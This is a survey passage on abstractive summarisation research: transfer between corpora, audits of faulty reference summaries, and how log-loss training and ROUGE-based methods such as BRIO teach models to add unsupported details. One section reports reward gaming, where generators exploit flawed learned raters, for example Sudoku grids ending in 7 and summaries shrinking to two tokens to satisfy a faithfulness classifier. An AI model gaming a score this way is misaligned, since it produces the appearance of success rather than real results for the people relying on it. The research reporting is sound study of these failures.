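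In *CDEvalSumm*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) extended the test to abstractive systems. They trained 11 systems on each of five corpora (CNN/DailyMail, XSum, medical papers, patents and Reddit posts) and tested every version on all five. Their summary measure, "stableness", divides each score by the score of the same system trained on the test corpus, then averages over all 25 combinations of training and test corpus. Five of these combinations use the same corpus for both and so always give 100%, which makes the average drop on other corpora look smaller than it is. The table excludes those five from its averages for other corpora.

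| System | Method | ROUGE-1, trained on the test corpus | ROUGE-1, trained on another corpus | Average share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | abstractive, pretrained | 42.9 | 28.9 | 67% |
| Transformer | abstractive, from scratch | 32.5 | 16.6 | 53% |
| BERT with matching | extractive, pretrained | 34.9 | 31.6 | 90% |
| Transformer | extractive, from scratch | 29.1 | 27.7 | 99% |

BART beat the best extractive system by eight points when both were trained on the corpus used for testing, but trailed it by almost three when neither was. *GSum* (2020) reports a similar result on three news corpora. Its abstractive model transferred less well than extractive ones, even when it was guided by sentences the extractive system had chosen.

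The 99% in the last row is weak evidence of transfer between corpora, because a system that has learned little beyond copying the opening sentences loses little when its training corpus changes. Lead-3 would keep exactly 100%, since it produces the same summary whatever the training corpus. When trained on the corpus it was tested on, the extractive Transformer scored 40.8 on CNN/DailyMail and 15.7 on XSum, while the opening sentences scored 40.3 and 16.4.

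### Lost shortcut or different style

Moving a system from CNN/DailyMail to XSum gives a rough estimate of how much of its drop in score comes from losing the opening-sentence shortcut. Xing and colleagues' sentence selector, trained on CNN/DailyMail, scored 16.8 in ROUGE-1 on XSum, 28 points below the 44.7 that Chen and colleagues reported for BART trained on XSum. Removing position information from the selector raised its score by 1.5 points. The best possible selection of sentences, chosen using the reference summary, scored 31.0, so about 14 of the 28 points are out of reach for any system that only copies sentences. The remaining 13 or so are the gap between the selector without position information and that best selection. The figures come from two laboratories with different systems, but the shortcut's share is small under any interpretation.

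One reason is that favouring the first sentence lowers scores only slightly on XSum. Jung and colleagues found that the first sentence of a stored XSum article scores 9.1 in average ROUGE and a random sentence 9.3, as expected, since XSum moves each article's real opening into the reference. A selector that stops favouring the first sentence therefore picks others that score about the same. The loss from the shortcut is probably larger in transfer between news and research papers.

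Differences in length and wording lower the score more. A system trained on CNN/DailyMail writes about 53 words, while an XSum reference has 23. Even if the system's summary contained every word of the reference, precision would be 23/53 and F only 0.61. The system has also learned to stay close to the article's phrasing, which XSum references do not. Points lost for these reasons are weak evidence that the system missed the main point. *A Pilot Study of Domain Adaptation Effect for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2017) had already suggested that systems learn what to select from one kind of text and how to write from another.

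A model can lose points on XSum without writing worse summaries. Chen and colleagues ran FactCC, an automatic checker that predicts whether the article supports each summary sentence. On XSum articles, it marked as supported 24.7% of the sentences from BART trained on XSum and 77.9% of those from BART trained on CNN/DailyMail. The checker is crude. It rejected 44% of sentences that one system had copied unchanged from patents, and it may simply give better results to text that resembles the article. But the difference is large, and it runs against the usual view that a model whose score drops on another corpus is writing worse summaries there. Part of the XSum-trained model's higher ROUGE may come from details that are in the reference summaries but not in the articles.

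## 2019 to 2022: how many reference summaries are faulty

How much a model can gain by imitating faulty references depends on how many there are. Between 2019 and 2022, four groups of researchers checked references from the main corpora, and their estimates of the faulty share range from 0.47% to 76.9%. Much of this spread comes from the groups' different definitions of a fault, though the corpora also differ in quality.

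### Leftover web text

Kryściński and colleagues read references from CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom and noticed that many bad ones followed the same few patterns. They then checked both corpora for these patterns with search expressions and simple rules, which caught links to other articles and news sites, placeholder text, stray HTML code and passages without information. In CNN/DailyMail, the rules flagged 0.47% of the training pairs, 5.92% of the validation pairs (used for tuning settings) and 4.19% of the test pairs. In Newsroom, they flagged about 3.2% of each part.

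The CNN/DailyMail percentages correspond to about 1,350 training, 790 validation and 480 test references, and the rate is nine times as high in the test part as in the training part. The division by date may explain this, since the test articles are the latest and a website may have started adding these links late in the period. The links are probably too rare in the training part for a model to reproduce them often. If so, they lower every system's test score slightly and do little to reward imitation.

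A pattern search finds only obvious structural flaws, so Koh, Ju and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization*, treat its result as a lower bound. Srivastava, Bhat and Pedanekar (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, reprint a CNN/DailyMail reference with flaws of another kind. The article describes the footballer Andros Townsend's goal for England against Italy and mentions his critic Paul Merson. The reference adds that Townsend answered Merson in a tweet and that Merson had attacked his display against Manchester United. The article mentions neither the tweet nor that match, but a pattern search would miss both errors because the sentences are ordinary English.

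### Unsupported words in XSum

To find unsupported content, a person has to compare the reference with the article. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) did this for XSum, which Narayan had helped build, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They drew 500 articles at random from the test set and trained their annotators in two pilot rounds. Three annotators read each article with its reference and marked every run of words that the article did not support, regardless of the summary's other qualities. Paraphrases and anything a reader could infer from the article did not count as unsupported.

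The annotators also sorted the marked passages into two types. Intrinsic errors combine material from the article into a statement that the article doesn't make, and extrinsic errors add material from outside it. For example, a reference about Zac Goldsmith's candidacy for mayor of London includes the year 2016, but the article never gives the year of the election. To illustrate the intrinsic type, Maynez and colleagues imagine a journalist who writes "President Obama" when the article mentions both Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting them. Both statements are true, even though the articles don't support them.

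A reference counted as faulty if all three annotators had marked at least one word in it. By this rule, 76.9% of the references contained unsupported content. Extrinsic additions appeared in 73.1% and intrinsic errors in 7.4%, so 3.6% had both. Later papers quote other numbers. Gehrmann and colleagues give "over 70%", which refers to extrinsic additions alone. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, cite 64.1%, but that is the extrinsic share for one model's summaries. The share of that model's summaries with either type was 73.1%, which happens to equal the extrinsic share for the references.

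The counting rule lowers the figure by requiring all three annotators to agree, and raises it by accepting a single word. The annotators agreed fairly well about which words to mark in the references, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Most additions were longer than a word. On average, each annotator marked 1.2 extrinsic passages per reference, each about seven words long. That is between eight and nine words in a sentence of about 23, so more than a third of a typical XSum reference has no support in the stored article.

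Maynez and colleagues attribute XSum's faulty references to its use of opening sentences as summaries, which they call a dataset artifact. XL-Sum has a similar design but a lower rate of faulty references. Gehrmann and colleagues report that a check in ten languages found unsupported information in 25% to 40% of XL-Sum's references. Some of the difference may come from the languages and the instructions to annotators.

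### Six classes of reference

Tejaswin and colleagues wanted to record what was wrong with a faulty pair and how demanding a sound one was. They defined six classes in order of priority. The first three cover faults, and the others cover increasing difficulty:

- Incomplete or irrelevant: the reference breaks off or has nothing to do with the article.
- Entity missing: it contains a name, date or event that is absent from the article.
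- Evidence missing: all its names and dates are in the article, but it relies on an idea that isn't.
- Extractive: it copies words from the article, mostly in their original order, with small changes.
- Paraphrase: it replaces or reorders most of the words but requires no reasoning.
- Inference: the writer had to reason, draw a conclusion or work out what an indirect expression refers to.

In one Gigaword example of inference, the article reports that a kidnap-for-ransom group had allegedly executed three Malaysian and Indonesian seamen, and the reference is "Abu Sayyaf hostages allegedly executed: report." The writer had to recognise that the kidnapped seamen were hostages.

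Two of the researchers independently labelled 200 pairs from each corpus. They chose the same class for 70% of the Gigaword pairs, 68% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs and 73% of the XSum pairs, and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team. Some disagreements were probably between two sound classes or two faulty ones, so they must have agreed at least this often on whether a pair was faulty.

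| Class | Gigaword | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or irrelevant | about 14% | 0% | 1% |
| Entity or evidence missing | about 31% | 18% | 54% |
| All faulty pairs | 44.5% | 18% | 55% |
| Extractive | 24.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Paraphrase or inference | 31% | 64% | 45% |

With samples of 200 pairs, the estimated share of faulty pairs has a margin of error of about seven percentage points for Gigaword and XSum and about five for CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail is therefore clearly cleaner than the other two by this measure, but the order of Gigaword and XSum is less certain.

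Tejaswin and colleagues regret allowing only one label per pair. Most of the XSum pairs with a missing entity could also have been labelled as paraphrase or inference, so the 45% in the table understates how much of XSum requires rewriting.

This scheme can also miss web fragments. One CNN/DailyMail reference describes an award to the footballer Didier Drogba and ends "CLICK HERE for all the latest Chelsea news". Tejaswin and colleagues labelled the pair as inference, one of the sound classes, although the last line is the kind of text Kryściński and colleagues were searching for.

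### What the faults do to scores

Tejaswin and colleagues collected the outputs of 27 summarisation systems and averaged their scores for each class. As expected, scores were lowest on pairs with irrelevant or incomplete references, which matter only in Gigaword. But the systems scored relatively well on pairs with missing entities or evidence in CNN/DailyMail and XSum. The length of the references helps to explain this for CNN/DailyMail, because one or two unsupported facts take up a small part of a 54-word reference and a system can still match the rest. The systems also scored well on these pairs under the automatic checker FactCC, so they seem to have kept to the article even where the reference did not.

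Length is a weaker explanation for XSum, where references average 21 words by the same count. Srivastava and colleagues found a hint of another. They used a program to find the named entities in each test reference (such as people, places, dates and numbers) and count those missing from the article. They then split the articles into four equal groups by the ROUGE-L score of BRIO, a strong summariser of the time. In XSum, the article lacked 46.0% of the reference's entities in the group where BRIO scored lowest and 52.6% in the group where it scored highest. In CNN/DailyMail, the share fell from 15.0% to 7.7% between the same groups.

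So the XSum references that BRIO matched best were also the ones with the most unsupported names. This is what one would expect if the model earned points for unsupported content on XSum but not on CNN/DailyMail. It is not proof, because the groups may differ in other ways, such as subject, and a program that looks for missing names will probably also count some that the article writes differently.

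### Research papers and WikiHow

The arXiv corpus pairs scientific papers from the online repository of that name with their abstracts, which have another type of fault. Koh and colleagues examined 743 of the corpus's test references from six fields, about half of them in physics, and found errors in more than 60%. In more than 15%, errors affected at least half of the abstract and made it unreadable. The other faulty ones usually had one or two bad sentences out of about ten.

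Koh and colleagues used the identifiers in the corpus to trace these abstracts back to the original papers. Many of the errors, such as missing content and sentences that break off at the end of a line, may come from pandoc, a document converter that the corpus's creators ran on the papers in bulk. If so, the original abstracts were intact, and extracting them again could repair many references. XSum cannot be repaired in a similar way, because putting the opening sentence back into the article would let a system copy it.

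No one appears to have published a comparable human audit of WikiHow. Koh and colleagues include it in a comparison of ten corpora but apply only automatic measures to it. One of these, coverage, is the share of the reference's words that fall in fragments shared with the article:

coverage = (|f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₖ|) / |S|,

where |f| is the length of a shared fragment in words and |S| is the length of the reference. WikiHow has the lowest coverage of the ten, at 0.61, compared with 0.68 for XSum and 0.89 for CNN/DailyMail. But coverage has the same blind spot as the n-gram counts for these corpora, so WikiHow's share of faulty references is unknown.

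### Why the figures differ

| Audit | References checked | What counted as a fault | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryściński and colleagues | all of CNN/DailyMail | leftover web text that fits a pattern | 0.47% training, 5.92% validation, 4.19% test |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | 200 from CNN/DailyMail | missing entity or evidence, or an unrelated or broken-off reference | 18% |
| Tejaswin and colleagues | 200 from XSum | the same | 55% |
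| Maynez and colleagues | 500 from XSum | at least one unsupported word | 76.9% |
| Koh and colleagues | 743 from arXiv | any error, mostly damaged text | over 60% |

In the CNN/DailyMail test set, 4.19% of references contain web fragments and 18% contain unsupported facts. The Drogba example has only the first fault, and the Townsend example only the second. If the two groups hardly overlap, about 22% of the test references have at least one of these faults. Someone who reads only the first audit could conclude that the corpus needs just a light clean-up with a few search expressions.

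The two XSum figures are based on different thresholds for the same fault. One XSum article reports that Hyundai would let American federal employees postpone car payments during a government shutdown, and the reference calls the shutdown "partial", a word the article does not use. Tejaswin and colleagues classed this pair as a paraphrase. An annotator working for Maynez and colleagues could have marked that word as unsupported, and if the other two annotators had done the same, the reference would have counted towards the 76.9%. The 22-point gap is too large to be sampling error.

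All of these audits check what a reference contains and largely ignore what it leaves out. The CNN/DailyMail reference that omits the death of a cruise passenger would pass them all. Koh and colleagues found a similar gap in the arXiv corpus, where abstracts in every field except quantitative biology omit the limitations of the research. Srivastava and colleagues tried to measure omission by automatically extracting each article's key phrases and counting how many appeared in the summary. CNN/DailyMail references contained 25% to 38% of these phrases, depending on the group of articles, while BRIO's summaries contained 42% to 50%. The measure favours long summaries and those that copy the article's wording, so it probably exaggerates the references' disadvantage.

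### Is a true addition a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether a true fact that is missing from the article should count as noise. Tejaswin and colleagues' classes treat any entity missing from the article as a fault. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) does the same for summaries written by models. In its main example, a model gives an event the wrong date, 2007, which doesn't appear in the article. The proposed correction replaces it with a date from the article. This method will also replace a correct date that the article doesn't mention, because it takes replacements only from the article.

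The best evidence for the strict view is that most of the claims models add are false. Maynez and colleagues gave annotators access to Wikipedia and Google and asked them whether the summaries with unsupported content were true. Even for the best of four models, 73.1% of summaries had unsupported content, and only about one in nine of those (7.8% of all summaries) were true. On these figures, forbidding all additions would lose few true statements.

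Maynez and colleagues nevertheless accept additions that are true and improve the summary. They point out that people naturally use background knowledge when they write summaries, and that a good sports report shows an understanding of the game. They did not check whether the XSum references were true, because the references were written by journalists and were "presumably factual". The 76.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many references are false.

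Cao and colleagues argue more directly that much unsupported content is useful. They took 800 summaries that the pretrained model BART generated for XSum test articles and labelled each of the 2,838 entities in them, searching the web when the article was not enough. The article supported 67.7% of the entities. Another 15.5% were unsupported but true, 14.8% were unsupported and either false or impossible to verify, and 1.9% came from the article but appeared in the wrong role. In one example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", while the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, which most readers would find more helpful.

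The two truth checks covered different models and counted different units, so their results may not conflict. Cao and colleagues judged each entity separately and found that half of the unsupported ones were true. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, and found that one unsupported summary in nine was true, with all three annotators having to call it true. If each unsupported entity had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, a summary with three of them would be entirely true one time in eight.

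Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?*, extend the argument to the references. They find that true but unsupported entities are common in summarisation corpora and attribute the models' true additions to them. In their view these entities are world knowledge that helps to connect what the article mentions, "not aberrations". Consistent with this, when Maynez and colleagues ran a classifier trained on MultiNLI over the XSum pairs, it rated 47.2% of the references as neutral towards the article and 20.0% as contradicting it. The references had the highest neutral share and the lowest contradicting share of the five sets of summaries tested, as one would expect if they mostly add facts. However, the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences, so its judgements about whole articles are rough.

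This position is weakest on what counts as world knowledge. Juncker's first name and office were common knowledge before he gave the speech in the article, but one could learn of the jogger and the police car in the Leigh-on-Sea story only from reports of that crash. Cao and colleagues count an entity as true if a web search confirms it, and a search could well confirm the jogger by finding the BBC page the reference came from. Their category of true additions therefore mixes background that a well-informed writer could supply with details that nobody could supply from the stored article.

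The share of references that count as clean depends more on the definition than on the corpus. Under the strict definition, 23.1% of XSum's references are clean, or about 47,000 of its training pairs if the test sample is typical. If all true additions are allowed, and the BBC's sentences are as accurate as Maynez and colleagues presume, nearly the whole corpus is clean.

The strict definition is also much easier to apply. Cao and colleagues identified unsupported entities with 92.9% accuracy by checking whether each entity in a model's summary appeared in the article, and their trained classifier was barely better, at 93.1%. For deciding whether an entity was true, the same check was 81.3% accurate and the classifier 91.0%. The classifier did better because it also used two probabilities for each entity, one from a language model that had the article and one from a model that did not.

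For the study of shortcuts, whether an addition is true matters less than whether it can be inferred from the article and general knowledge together. If it can't, a model can match the reference only by guessing, even if the addition is true. Both definitions have drawbacks for training a summariser that people will use. Strict cleaning would discard references that add "Jean-Claude" or the jogger, and the resulting model would write "Mr Juncker" for readers who may not know who he is. Cleaning by truth alone would keep both, and the model would still learn to add details it can't infer.

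## 2020 to 2026: how training on faulty references teaches the faults

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argue in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that log loss leads a model to learn the faults in its training references, because imitating them lowers the loss. A model might avoid these faults if it learned only what references and articles have in common.

### Why log loss favours imitation

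Take reports about town councils, and suppose that 30% of their references give a name that the article lacks, with nothing in the article to indicate which ones do. Let p be the probability that the model gives to adding a name. Its average loss for this choice is

L(p) = −0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p).

If 30% of the references add a name, a model that adds one with probability p has an average loss of L = −0.3 ln p − 0.7 ln(1 − p). The slope of L is −0.3/p + 0.7/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.3, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61. A model that adds a name with probability 0.01 has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, and one that gives a name zero probability has an infinite loss. Training therefore moves the model towards adding a name 30% of the time, or 60% of the time if 60% of the references did so.

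Kang and Hashimoto state the general rule in terms of the KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities that is zero only when they are identical:

KL(references, model) = log loss − entropy of the references.

Log loss is the entropy of the references, which measures how much they vary, plus the gap between the model's distribution and theirs. The entropy does not depend on the model, so any reduction in log loss narrows the gap by the same amount. Given enough data and a flexible enough network, the model with the lowest loss reproduces the references' habits, including their faults, in their exact proportions.

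Kang and Hashimoto read 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% contained facts missing from the source text. One headline about a Microsoft software release ends with "Thursday", although the source sentence gives no day. A model that gives "Thursday" a high probability there will also add days to other headlines. The headlines with new facts had an average loss of 34.3, against 20.5 for the rest, so about a third of the headlines produced nearly half of the total loss. Kang and Hashimoto therefore propose loss truncation, which discards the references with the highest loss.

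They also fit a single bell curve to data with one main cluster and a smaller one some distance away. The curve with the lowest log loss peaks between the clusters, where there are almost no data. This example is too pessimistic for summarisation, because a large language model is flexible enough to represent both sound and faulty references. It is more likely to reproduce both kinds than to produce something in between.

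### The habit and the fact

When a reference includes a fact missing from the article, a model can learn that summaries should include that type of fact, though it usually cannot learn the fact itself because the article gives no clue to it. *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (Goyal, Xu and colleagues, 2021) shows an XSum training pair about a rugby player who re-signs for Bristol. The article calls him Lam, and the reference adds his first name, his position, the club's division and the year his contract ends. These details don't help a model summarise an article about a different player, but BBC sports reports probably supply details of these types often, and a model can learn to do the same.

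The model then has to fill the gaps itself. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (Xu and Durrett, 2021) gives an example from XSum, an article about a mountain biker who is called only Atherton in the sentences the paper quotes. BART, fine-tuned on XSum, wrote that Britain's Laura Atherton had won the UCI Mountain Bike World Cup. It correctly added UCI, the abbreviation for cycling's governing body, which was not in its input, but the rider's first name is Rachel, not Laura.

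### From probabilities to summaries

Most summarisers search for the most likely text, which exaggerates habits found in most of the references and hides those found in a minority. A model that gives a probability of 0.3 to adding a name would leave it out every time, while a habit found in 70% of the references would appear every time. This may be one reason why unsupported facts cause less trouble in CNN/DailyMail, where a minority of references have them, than in XSum, where most do.

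Goyal and colleagues observed the same effect with copying. As they trained BART on CNN/DailyMail, it gave steadily higher probabilities to references that reworded the article. Its summaries still copied heavily because copying remained more likely.

However, a fault that appears in only a few references can become the model's most likely output if its wording never varies. Suppose that 2% of the references for some kind of article are the same stock sentence and the other 98% are sound. A model that learns these proportions gives the stock sentence a probability of 0.02, while the many possible sound summaries share the other 0.98. If the model gives each word of a 20-word sound summary a probability of 0.8, which is high, the whole summary has a probability of 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The stock sentence is then the most likely single output, even though a sound summary of some kind is 49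 times as likely.

Search methods correct for this to some extent. They usually divide the log probability of a text by its length, or by a power of its length, because short texts would otherwise be chosen too often. A stock sentence of five words with a probability of 0.02 has an average log probability of −0.78 per word, compared with −0.22 for the 20-word sentence, so the sound sentence is chosen. This correction does not help with long stock phrases, because each word after the first few is almost certain.

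### Guessing raises ROUGE

Summarisation models are trained to minimise log loss, but researchers choose between them by ROUGE. Suppose the reference is "Mayor Ann Lee has opened a new bridge in Leeds" and the article does not name the mayor. The table compares three summaries a model might write.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 F | ROUGE-2 F |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor has opened a new bridge in Leeds | 0.84 | 0.71 |
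| Mayor Ann Lee has opened a new bridge in Leeds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mayor Tom Fox has opened a new bridge in Leeds | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A wrong name lowers the score only a little, because it adds just two unmatched words to a sentence that otherwise fits. If a guess is right with probability c, its average ROUGE-1 is c + 0.8(1 − c). This exceeds the 0.84 scored by a summary that keeps to the article when c is above 21%. For ROUGE-2 the threshold is about 12%. A system that guesses the name and is right a quarter of the time therefore scores higher than one that keeps to the article, even though three out of four of its summaries name the wrong mayor.

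The threshold depends on what the article contains. If it gives the surname, the cautious summary can begin "Mayor Lee" and score 0.95 in ROUGE-1, so guessing the first name raises the expected score only when the guess is right more than 47% of the time. Guessing also helps only if the references include details missing from the article, as they do in XSum. If the reference begins "The mayor", adding any name lowers the score, even the correct one.

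Because ROUGE rewards the imitation of invalid references, Kang and Hashimoto did not expect it to show the full benefit of loss truncation.

### Training on the score itself

Fine-tuning with the log loss does not use ROUGE, so ROUGE rewards guessing only when researchers use it to compare models or decide when to stop training. Other methods use ROUGE in training itself, including BRIO, the summariser that did best on the XSum references with the most unsupported names.

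Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, began by testing whether BART could rank its own summaries. For each CNN/DailyMail article, they took the candidates with the highest and lowest ROUGE, which differed by about 20 points on average. BART gave the higher-scoring one the higher probability only 54.8% of the time, little better than chance. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for matching the reference word by word and does not train it to compare two imperfect summaries.

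BRIO adds that comparison. The fine-tuned model writes several different summaries of each training article, and a program ranks them by ROUGE against the reference. Training then adds a penalty for each pair in which Sᵢ ranks above Sⱼ:

max(0, f(Sⱼ) − f(Sᵢ) + (j − i)λ).

Here f(S) is the log probability of a summary, adjusted for its length, and λ is a constant that sets the margin. The penalty for a pair falls to zero only when f is higher for the better summary by at least the margin, which grows with the distance between their ranks. Liu and colleagues combine the penalty with the ordinary log loss. This raised ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 47.78 on CNN/DailyMail, starting from BART, and from 47.46 to 49.07 on XSum, starting from PEGASUS.

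BRIO's ranking penalty uses the order of the candidates and ignores how far apart their scores are. With only two candidates, one that says "The mayor" and one that guesses a name, the model minimises its average penalty by preferring the guess when it is right more than 50% of the time and the cautious summary otherwise. For a system maximising ROUGE-1 directly, the threshold would be 21%. BRIO still teaches a model to add any detail that usually matches the references, whether or not the article supports it.

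BRIO gained more than twice as much on CNN/DailyMail as on XSum, although XSum's references contain far more unsupported content. The two experiments started from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of BRIO's gain comes from something other than matching that content, such as choosing better what to include.

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, give a more general account of what happens when a model trains on a flawed score. In the systems they study, people rate some texts, a program learns to predict the ratings, and a text generator then learns to produce whatever the program rates highly. They identify three ways for bad text to earn a high rating:

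- People made consistent mistakes in the ratings.
- Some irrelevant feature happened to occur mostly in good examples.
- The generator produces texts unlike any that people rated, so the program's ratings for them are arbitrary.

They demonstrate the effect of mistaken ratings with Sudoku grids, which a program can check exactly. They trained the rating program on a million grids, half labelled valid. The half labelled valid included 500 invalid grids that ended in 7, and no other training grid ended in 7. The rating program was right on 99.3% of test grids, but it accepted all of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7. A generator trained to get high ratings from it soon ended about 85% of its grids in 7, and fewer than 15% of its grids were valid.

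A generator trained with the log loss on the same 500,000 grids labelled valid, including the 500 bad ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. A model trained with the log loss learns a fault in proportion to its frequency, here one in a thousand, whereas a model trained to maximise a score learns whatever scores highest, however rare it was in the data. So a small share of faulty references could do more harm when training on a score than when training with the log loss.

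ROUGE is harder to exploit than these learned ratings because it compares each summary with the reference for that article. A stock sentence scores almost nothing unless that reference contains it. Replacing ROUGE with an automatic measure of faithfulness does not remove the problem either. Pang and colleagues trained BART to summarise groups of articles and rewarded it when a classifier labelled the summary as supported by the articles. More than 90% of its summaries shrank to two tokens or fewer. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens, so the classifier had not been trained to reject shorter ones.

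### Taking the article away

A model that has learned the habits of the references independently of the articles should show some of them when it has no article, or the wrong one. Xu and Durrett tested BART in this way. For every word of a summary, they compared the full model's probabilities with those of the same fine-tuned model without the article and those of BART before fine-tuning, both given only the summary so far. For each comparison, they added up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which gives a distance from 0 to 2.

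On XSum, 69.6% of the words depended on the article, meaning that neither model without the article came close to the full model. For 17.6%, mostly function words and completions such as "Khan" after "Sadiq", both models did. For 2.1%, only the fine-tuned model came close, so its prediction must have come from XSum's references. One example was the phrase "in our series of letters from African journalists", which opens about 0.5% of XSum summaries. Length correction does not stop long stock phrases like this one. The model had also memorised ways of writing sums of money.

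The 2.1% is not an estimate of unsupported content, because the models without the article still had the beginning of the summary, which the full model had written with access to the article. Many unsupported words, like "Laura" in the Atherton summary, also depend on the article in some way without being faithful to it.

Xu and Durrett also found a shortcut that needs no faulty references. On CNN/DailyMail, even before any fine-tuning, BART sometimes confidently predicted the next word, such as "Jenner" after "Kylie". Xu and Durrett searched OpenWebText, a collection of web pages used to pretrain language models, and found matches for 512 of the 11,490 test examples (4.46%). A model can recall part of a matched reference instead of summarising the article.

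Song, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Model Intrinsic Features of Fine-tuning based Text Summarization Models for Factual Consistency*, compared the probabilities that BART models gave to the important words in reference summaries when shown the right article and when shown a different one. They tested a model fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and another fine-tuned on XSum, using Newsroom, which neither had trained on. For references that copied heavily from their article, the CNN/DailyMail model gave the important words an average probability of 0.775 with the right article and 0.085 with another. The XSum model gave them 0.600 and 0.083.

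Song and colleagues conclude that the XSum model depends less on the article, since its probability fell by less when it was given the wrong one. But the two models' probabilities were almost equal with the wrong article, so the XSum model's fell less because it started lower. It may have started lower only because the model favours summaries that reword the article, and so assigns less probability to copied text. For references with little copying, the difference between the models nearly disappears.

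Their other experiment is more convincing because it stays within one corpus, drawn from a single website. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on XSum's references alone and used its loss to measure how predictable each reference is without the article. They used BART to measure the loss with the article. Then they split the training pairs into two equal halves by the difference between the two losses, which shows how much the article helped, and fine-tuned a new BART on each half.

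The model trained on the half of the pairs in which the article helped most scored 21.40 on QuestEval, an automatic question-answering measure of consistency, and the model trained on the other half scored 20.77. The gap of 0.63 is small but far outside the margins of error from eight repeated runs (at most 0.09). On CNN/DailyMail the same split made no clear difference. One article describes a lightsaber combat school in Cheltenham that has six pupils so far. The summary from the model trained on the less useful half warned Star Wars fans that they might want to think twice before taking up lightsaber combat. The summary from another model, trained on the half whose references were easiest for GPT-2 to predict, said that hundreds of people were taking part.

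### Training references that return as outputs

Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) found whole training references in their models' output while studying noisy input for *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*. They fine-tuned PEGASUS on four corpora, then inserted irrelevant text, such as lines of computer code, between the sentences of unseen articles. When code made up half of each article, the XSum model's output was often unrelated to the article. It produced one training reference, "All images are copyrighted.", 62 times on the validation set, compared with 7 times on the same articles without the code.

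That sentence is the reference for 39 XSum training articles. At that rate, it would be the reference for about two of the 11,332 validation articles, so the model produced it nearly thirty times as often on the damaged articles as expected from its training data. The 7 cases on undamaged articles may be reasonable imitations, since a page of photographs can open with a copyright notice. Krishna and colleagues suggest that a model confused by its input falls back on frequent sentences from training.

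Faulty references explain only part of the failure. The XSum model's most common output on damaged articles was a lone full stop, which it produced 145 times. A model fine-tuned on Reddit posts also tended to repeat a few bad summaries, but the models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and SamSum did not. If faulty references were the only cause, the CNN/DailyMail model would probably produce some web fragments too, though its training set contains few of them.

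### When during training models learn the faults

Goyal and colleagues saved BART and PEGASUS at ten stages of fine-tuning and had each version summarise the same 800 articles from each corpus. They used an automatic checker to count the summary sentences with factual errors. On XSum the errors increased during fine-tuning, although the researchers had expected them to decline as the models learned more about the task.

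BART reached XSum's level of rewording after 10% of its training. Its ROUGE-1 then rose from 41.9 to 44.7 and its factual errors gradually increased, while the amount of rewording stayed about the same. Both increases fit the argument about guessing, since unsupported details raise the score when they match the reference and are errors when they don't. The increases don't prove it, because choosing better content would also raise ROUGE.

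Goyal and colleagues also tracked the probabilities a model gave to single words in a training reference about a suspect package at an MP's office in Belfast. The model soon gave a high probability to "package", which the article supports. It took longer to learn "Party", which does not appear in the article, and gave it a lower probability. They found that models generally gave unsupported words lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training.

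Stopping training early could therefore limit the faults, but on XSum, stopping BART after a tenth of its training would have lowered ROUGE-1 by 2.8 points. A researcher choosing between versions by ROUGE would keep the last one, which makes more errors.

### Fine-tuning current language models

The models in these experiments date from 2019 and 2020, and people now often ask a language model for a summary without fine-tuning it. When they do fine-tune, the effect persists. Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024, on hospital records. The model had to turn a doctor's account of a patient's stay into a summary for the patient. They compared a version that was only prompted with one fine-tuned on summaries written by clinicians.

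Two clinicians marked the errors independently, without knowing which model had written which summary, and then settled their disagreements. Fine-tuning almost doubled the number of errors.

| Type of error | Prompt only | Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Other unsupported content | 10 | 16 |
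| Contradiction of the record | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 29 | 57 |

Unsupported additions account for the whole increase, rising from 21 to 50, while contradictions stayed about the same. The log-loss argument predicts this if the clinicians' summaries contain facts that the record lacks, and they very probably do. According to the annotation guidelines, doctors draw on more than the account of the stay when they write to a patient, but the model receives only that account. The pairs therefore have the same defect as XSum's, where the supporting sentence is missing from the article.

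After fine-tuning, fluency ratings rose from 4.05 to 4.53 and coherence improved, but consistency with the record fell from 4.08 to 3.03. A reader without the record would probably prefer the fine-tuned summaries. The error counts are raw, so longer summaries could explain some of the increase in errors, and the counts for individual error types are small.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares errors in a model's training inputs with errors in its target answers. It covers three language models and tests them on judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French, but not on summarisation. The researchers either replaced 20% to 40% of the target answers with wrong ones or put typing or grammatical errors into the same share of the inputs.

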